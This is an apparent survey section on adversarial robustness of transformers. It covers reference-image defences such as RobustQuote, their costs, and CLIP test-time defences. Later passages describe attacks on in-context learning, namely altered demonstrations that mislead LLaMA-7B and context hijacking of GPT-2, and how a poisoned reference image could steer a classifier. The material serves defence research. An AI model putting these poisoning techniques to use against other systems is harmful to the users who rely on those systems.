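RobustQuote avoids this problem because it was trained on the classes it has to recognise. In the theory's terms, it already has U, so further examples would add nothing.

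The few-shot anomaly detector is closer to the theory in one respect, since it receives a few images of a product that it may never have seen. But these images are all defect-free, so it cannot learn from them which differences matter for finding defects. Its DINOv2 features come from standard pretraining.

Kumano tested whether the effect extends to a more realistic model, a six-layer transformer with softmax attention. Each task was to distinguish two classes that the model had not seen in pretraining, with 50 examples of each. The model still received each image as a single token. It contained the image's main components, a compressed description of up to 512 numbers. The attacker could change this description by an ℓ2 length that, spread evenly over a 64 × 64 colour image, would alter each value by about 5 levels out of 255. The figures are accuracies in percent, clean / robust, for two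 of the datasets:

| Pretraining | Tiny ImageNet | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77.4 / 27.6 | 78.0 / 23.8 |
| Adversarial | 67.0 / 52.8 | 74.6 / 62.4 |

Adversarial pretraining improved robust accuracy by 25 and 39 points. But robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is hardly better than the 50% that always giving the same answer would achieve. On Caltech-256, the model has learned something robust about new classes from clean examples, though its 62.4% accuracy is far too low for practical use. The experiment did not vary the number of examples or replace them with uninformative ones.

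### Adversarial training without references

A separate theory describes how adversarial training alone affects attention. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified vision transformer with one softmax self-attention layer and a fixed linear output. The model uses no reference images and learns the classes from its training data, as an ordinary classifier does.

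Each image in their model consists of M patches. One patch contains a signal, either μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the class, and the rest contain random noise. The two signal vectors have the same length ‖μ‖ and are at right angles to each other. The attacker may shift each patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. A good network should learn to attend to the signal patch and ignore the noise.

The result depends on the perturbation budget ε used in training. If ε is at most of the order of ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the length of the query and key vectors, training proceeds much as it does on clean images, and attention learns to find the signal. With a larger budget that is still below the order of ‖μ‖, the perturbations cancel what attention would have learned. Every patch then keeps a weight of about 1/M, and the transformer acts as a linear classifier on the average patch. This classifier can still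 be robust, but training it takes about M times as many steps and either a stronger signal or more images.

In both cases, the network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still classify new attacked images well, which theorists call benign overfitting. The bound on its robust error is

exp(−C (‖μ‖ − ε)²/σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and C is a constant. As in Kumano's model, the error depends on how much of the signal remains after the attack. If the attacker can remove half of it, the exponent shrinks to a quarter.

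At a budget of ‖μ‖ or more, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%. Robust classification in this model becomes impossible at a smaller budget, although Zhang and colleagues describe their range of workable budgets as almost tight. The two signal vectors are √2‖μ‖ apart, so an attacker with a budget of 0.71‖μ‖ can move both to their midpoint. The classifier then has to give the same answer for both classes, so its robust error is at least 50%.

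In experiments on artificial images with 16 patches, the networks began to generalise, as the theory predicted, once the number of training images times the squared signal-to-noise ratio passed a roughly constant value. Most of these experiments used a small perturbation budget, 5% of the signal's length. The paper reports the same pattern for noisy versions of real images and for a standard ViT-Base.

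The collapse of attention at larger budgets could be a problem for defences that match an input with references. If training had the same effect on cross-attention, every reference would get the same weight, and the output would be an average with no information about the input. This did not happen to RobustQuote at 8/255, since even the version with the module after the last block, which relied entirely on these weights, classified most clean images correctly.

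## Choosing, storing and protecting the reference images

Kumano's theorems assume that clean examples are available and do not account for the computation needed to process them. A working defence has to collect the reference images, run them through the network for each draw, and keep attackers from altering them.

### What ten references cost

The extra block in *RobustQuote* adds 11% to the network's weights but more than doubles the time and memory needed to classify images. On an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, the plain DeiT3-T classified a batch of 64 CIFAR-10 images in 66 ms and used 29.3 MB of memory. With RobustQuote, the same batch took 170 ms and 64.7 MB.

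Processing the reference images probably accounts for little of the delay. One draw adds ten images to a batch of 64, so if time is proportional to the number of images, they take about 10 of the extra 104 ms. Most of the rest presumably goes to the rectification module, which compares every input patch with every patch of all ten references. The ablation showed no clear benefit from this module, so the slowest part of RobustQuote may also be the least useful. The paper gives no timings without the module.

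Larger photographs would need more memory and computation. A batch of 64 colour images at 224 × 224 pixels takes up 38.5 MB at the usual 32-bit precision, more than the plain network's reported total, so the timing test probably used much smaller images. Doubling an image's height and width gives four times as many patches and 16 times as many comparisons.

### Sharing a draw and storing features

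RobustQuote limits the computation needed for the references by using one draw of ten images for the whole batch of 64 inputs. If each input had its own draw, the network would have to process 640 reference images. Sharing does not reduce the number of patch comparisons, because each input still has to be compared with each reference.

When a batch shares one draw, an unlucky set of references can also affect all 64 answers. If the accuracy tests used batches of 64 too, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were tested with only 157 draws, so the results are less certain than those of 10,000 independent trials. Keeping the same draw for many batches would be riskier, because a query attack such as Square could then tune an image against fixed references.

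A defender can avoid the reference passes by computing the features in advance. The references go through the early blocks separately from the input, so their features after block 7 stay the same until someone retrains the network. A transformer of this size typically uses vectors of 192 numbers. At 32-bit precision, the class tokens of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take up 38 MB, and the patch tokens would take up 7.5 GB if each image had 196 patches. For the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, the class tokens would need about 1 GB and the patch tokens about 193 GB.

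If the defender stores features for the whole pool, any combination of images can still be drawn, so the draw stays just as random. Storing only 100 images per class would reduce the number of possible draws from about 10³⁷ to 10²⁰. That is still far too many for an attacker to guess the draw, but the attacker could tune a perturbation to those 1,000 specific images rather than to the ten classes in general.

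With ten classes and a batch of 64, storage would save only the estimated 10 ms. It matters more for tasks with many classes and for single images, where the network otherwise has to process ten references to classify one input.

### From ten classes to a thousand

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so adding one reference per class would increase a batch of 64 images to 1,064, nearly 17 times as many. Scaling up the times measured on small images in proportion gives a rough estimate of 1 second for the references and 9 seconds for the rest of the extra work, compared with 66 ms for the plain network. With 196 patches per image, comparing 64 inputs with 1,000 references produces 2.5 billion scores, or 9.8 GB for a single attention map. The reference-aware form of rectification uses two such maps. Processing one class at a time would reduce the memory needed but not the computation.

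Both peer reviewers of *RobustQuote* raised concerns about the computation it adds. One wrote that the paper mentioned the computation needed for datasets with many classes but did not resolve the problem, and asked for a comparison of the robustness gained with the computation added. The other warned that the added delay could rule out real-time use and small devices. The authors accepted the limitation and added a discussion of it. They also proposed using references that are not tied to particular classes, so that the designer could fix their number in advance, but said they had no finished experiments. No later test of the idea seems to have appeared.

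Quotation works because the references drawn always include an image of the right class. With the proposed 20 references for 1,000 classes, most inputs would have no reference of their own class, and the network would have to recognise a class from its pattern of similarity to unrelated images. The paper suggests that these references would only need to be free of perturbations, which fits the rectification module better than quotation.

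A simpler option would be to drop rectification and store the class tokens. Each draw would then require only 1,000 keys and 1,000 values. Accuracy could still suffer, because the softmax has to put most of its weight on one reference among many. With ten classes, a score lead of 4.4 gives the right reference 90% of the weight. With 1,000 classes, the same lead gives it only 7.5%, and reaching 90% requires a lead of 9.1.

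### Learned prototypes instead of pictures

A prototype is a single vector that represents a class. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-DPNP, a training method in which clean images determine the prototypes. The network predicts the class whose prototype has the largest dot product with the input's features, so the prototypes are also the final layer's weights.

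Each training step uses clean and attacked versions of the same images. The clean images update both the prototypes and the rest of the network. The attacked images update only the rest of the network, which must learn to place their features near the prototypes. The loss also pushes each prototype away from the one nearest to it and, as in TRADES, penalises differences between the predictions for the clean and the attacked image.

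The tests used ResNet-18, a convolutional network, with a budget of 8/255. The attacks were white-box, and the method has no random draw to hide. Accuracies are in percent, for CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100:

| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.78 / 57.91 | 52.75 / 29.17 | 48.20 / 24.98 |
| TRADES | 81.38 / 57.99 | 53.18 / 30.17 | 49.00 / 25.06 |
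| AT-HE | 80.28 / 57.11 | 50.77 / 29.35 | 47.29 / 25.73 |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63 / 59.77 | 53.68 / 30.80 | 49.18 / 25.39 |

AT-HE is a variant of adversarial training that compares features by angle. Adv-DPNP has the best clean accuracy on both datasets, but its lead over TRADES under AutoAttack is only 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100, which could be due to chance. The other methods differ from Adv-DPNP in both their losses and how they update the final layer, so the table does not show how much the clean-only updates contribute.

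The method separates the classes well. On CIFAR-10, the two closest prototypes are 94.5° apart, near the maximum of 96.4° possible for ten vectors. The two closest class weights from TRADES are 74.1° apart. If an image's features start near their own class's prototype, wider separation means an attack has to move them further to reach another class.

Prototypes solve the storage problem, since 1,000 classes need only 1,000 vectors, as in any ordinary classifier. But they also remove the unpredictability that provides most of RobustQuote's measured advantage.

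### Anchors made from the input itself

Two defences for CLIP use several altered copies of the input instead of reference images or class prototypes. They compute features for the copies and use these to correct the features of the original. The reasoning is that a perturbation is tuned to one exact image, so rotating the image or adding noise should weaken the attack more than it changes what the picture shows. Unlike reference images, these copies come from pixels that the attacker controls.

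Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, use five copies: one mirrored and four rotated by 15° or 30° in either direction. If f is the feature vector of the input and f₁ to f₅ are those of the copies, the correction is

f* = f + 7 · average of (f_i − f)

The new vector thus goes seven times as far as the average copy, and the method then rescales it to length one. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would push the features away from the copies and contradict the paper's explanation. The correction applies only if the five differences point in similar directions, a pattern the paper reports as typical of attacked images. Processing 1,000 images took 18.4 seconds with this method and 3.6 seconds with plain CLIP.

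The main test used PGD-10 to attack plain CLIP with a budget of 4/255. Average accuracy over 13 datasets was 80.9% on the attacked images and 60.2% on clean ones. Real robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so the attack must have helped the defence.

Su and Balogh explain that PGD uses the correct label to push an image's features directly away from the right class, so reversing that push leads back to the right class, even for images that CLIP would have misclassified without an attack. They tested this on six datasets with attacks that vary in how much they reveal about the label. ATAC's accuracy on clean images averages 58.1% across these datasets.

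| Attack on plain CLIP | Accuracy of CLIP | Accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| PGD, budget 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| PGD that stops at the first mistake | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| PGD that only moves the features, without using the label | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 0.2% | 35.4% |

None of these attacks was designed to account for the defence. The paper also reports adaptive attacks designed with full knowledge of it, including the five copies and the threshold for correcting. The stronger one is designed to trigger the correction and make it lead to a wrong answer. On another set of six datasets, it reduced average accuracy from 79.7% to 7.7%. These averages are calculated from the individual results, and the paper's own are slightly lower. The attack used only ten steps, so a longer one might reduce accuracy further.

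Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, adapt the size of the correction to each image. They first add weak and then stronger random noise to the input and measure how far the features move each time, d_low and d_high. The relative increase is

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

Attacked images tend to have a larger r, and r grows with the attacker's budget. The defence makes ten copies of the image with noise of standard deviation 0.03 + 0.042r and averages their features to get an anchor. For example, if the features move by 0.2 under weak noise and by 0.5 under stronger noise, r is 1.5 and the noise for the copies is 0.093. The corrected features lie on the line from the original features through the anchor, at twice the anchor's distance from the original. To avoid altering the features of clean images, the defence skips the correction when r is small and CLIP's prediction barely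 changes when the image is slightly altered.

The next table gives average accuracy in percent over 12 datasets under PGD-10. AOM is an earlier method that uses a fixed amount of noise.

| Budget | None | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 66.52 | 3.40 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| AOM | 50.60 | 55.86 | 49.62 | 30.83 | 13.33 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38 | 58.47 | 61.04 | 59.92 | 59.83 |

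Malik and colleagues state that the attack is computed on plain CLIP, without access to the defence. They consider this realistic for attackers who have the public model but don't know what a user has added to it. The results do not measure robustness against attackers who know more. The attack does less damage at 4/255 than at 1/255, even though every perturbation allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so it is far from optimal against this defence.

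The evaluation attacks only images that plain CLIP classifies correctly, so the defence gets no credit for images that the attack accidentally helps it to recognise. This avoids one of the problems with ATAC's evaluation. However, the attack still uses the correct label and may leave a direction that the defence can reverse. An adaptive attack like the one on ATAC would show how much of the 60% remains.

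Making copies of the input also doesn't necessarily take less compute than using references. ReACT-CLIP needs about 14 passes through CLIP's image encoder for each corrected image, while RobustQuote shares its ten reference passes across a whole batch.

### When someone alters the references

Reference images can protect a network only if they are clean. Most of the evidence about altered reference images comes from studies of in-context learning. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* proves that an attacker can make a one-layer linear transformer give any chosen answer by replacing one example, even when the new input is clean.

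The model in the theorem predicts a number rather than a class, and its output is essentially the average of yₙ(xₙ·z) over the examples. Suppose nine of ten examples contribute a total of 30, and the attacker wants an output of −5. The ten contributions must then total −50, so the altered example must contribute −80. If its features have a dot product of 4 with the new input, a label of −20 is enough. The attacker can instead keep any nonzero label and change the features. The averaging step does not reject outliers, and the theorem does not limit the size of the change.

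Experiments with eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers gave similar results. Altering the features of one example among 40 brought the output close to the attacker's target, while attacks on the labels generally had to change several examples. Adversarial training helped considerably, and training against three altered examples gave significant protection against seven. A longer list of examples made the model more robust when the number of altered examples stayed the same, but not when the proportion stayed the same. This suggests that adding images from an equally unreliable source would not help protect a reference pool.

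Altered examples can also mislead a model on inputs that the attacker has never seen. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that changes letters and words in the examples given to a language model but leaves the question alone. On a topic classification task, the attack on LLaMA-7B succeeded 59% of the time with one example and 98% with eight, since more examples gave the attacker more text to change. One version produced examples that worked on 72% of new questions. A poisoned reference pool would pose the same kind of danger, because every user's inputs are compared with the same images.

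### Correct examples that mislead

An unaltered example can still cause a wrong answer. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect context hijacking and studies it with examples that have the right label but closely resemble an input of the opposite class.

Suppose the sign of the first feature determines the class, so the input (0.5, 3) belongs to class +1. The example (−0.01, 3) belongs to class −1, but it is almost identical to the input. In simple linear attention, it contributes about −9 to the score. A typical example of class +1, such as (2, 0), contributes only 1, so it takes nine such examples to outweigh the misleading one.

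The same paper shows the effect in language models by repeating the true statement that the tennis player Rafael Nadal is not good at basketball. Two repetitions made a 12-layer GPT-2 output basketball as his best sport, while a 36-layer version needed 11. Li and colleagues theorise that deeper models resist better because they can adjust their answer in smaller steps. But the experiments with altered examples found no consistent benefit from depth, so depth may not protect against examples that an attacker has optimised.

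For a defence with random references, the equivalent would be a draw in which the dog looks very much like the cat in the input. Removing ambiguous pictures from the pool should make such draws rarer, but would also make draws more alike and easier to attack on average.

### What a poisoned pool would do to these defences

*RobustQuote* reports no tests with altered or mislabelled references, so we have to infer their effects from its design. Mislabelled images should do limited harm at inference because the labels are used only to sort the pool. The network would still process a cat filed under "dog" as a cat. If that image were drawn, the references would include two cats and no dog, which matters mainly when the input is a dog. If 1% of the dog images are mislabelled, this happens in 1% of draws. Defences that take a vote among stored labels would instead count the wrong label directly.

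A deliberately altered reference would be more dangerous, because the attacker would control one of the values that quotation averages and the key paired with it. They could design the image to match almost any query and carry the features of a truck, and the later blocks would then process most clean inputs as trucks. RobustQuote's adversarial training attacks only the input, so it doesn't train the network to resist altered references.

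When a defence draws one reference image at random from each class, the chance of picking a poisoned image rises with the number of classes. If 1% of the images in every class are poisoned, a draw from ten classes contains at least one poisoned image 9.6% of the time, and nearly every draw from 1,000 classes does. Using the same draw for every input in a batch would expose the whole batch to any poisoned image in it.

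If one reference image shows a scratch, the few-shot anomaly detector could miss similar scratches on every later product, since one close match is enough to make a patch look normal. But a person can inspect four reference images carefully, which is impossible with the billions in a web-scale database.

A defender can record a cryptographic hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each reference image and its stored features to detect later changes. The features need this protection as much as the images do, because an attacker who can edit the features directly can give them values that no real picture could produce. A hash cannot be used to tell whether an image was already poisoned when the defender collected it.

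### References from different conditions

Clean references can also fail when they come from a different camera, season or type of image than the input. RobustQuote's experiments do not cover this case because the references always came from the same dataset as the test images. Its rectification module is meant to correct patches that look unlike the references, so it could alter harmless patches affected by fog or poor lighting. In the quotation module, such conditions can shift the query and reduce the margin by which it matches the right reference over the others, as an attack does.

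The anomaly detector is probably more sensitive, because it treats any distance from the references as evidence of a defect. If new lighting leaves the patch tokens at an angle of 35° to their nearest references, their distance is 0.18. This exceeds the alarm threshold of 0.15 from the earlier example, so the detector would reject every product even without an attack. Retaking the reference images under the new lighting should fix this, and it is easy to do because each product needs only a few.

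Anchors made from the input avoid the mismatch because they come from the same picture. Malik and colleagues measured average accuracy across ImageNet and four variants of it, including sketches and artistic renditions. It was 45.8% on clean images and 41.3% to 43.0% under PGD-10 attacks, which again did not take the defence into account.
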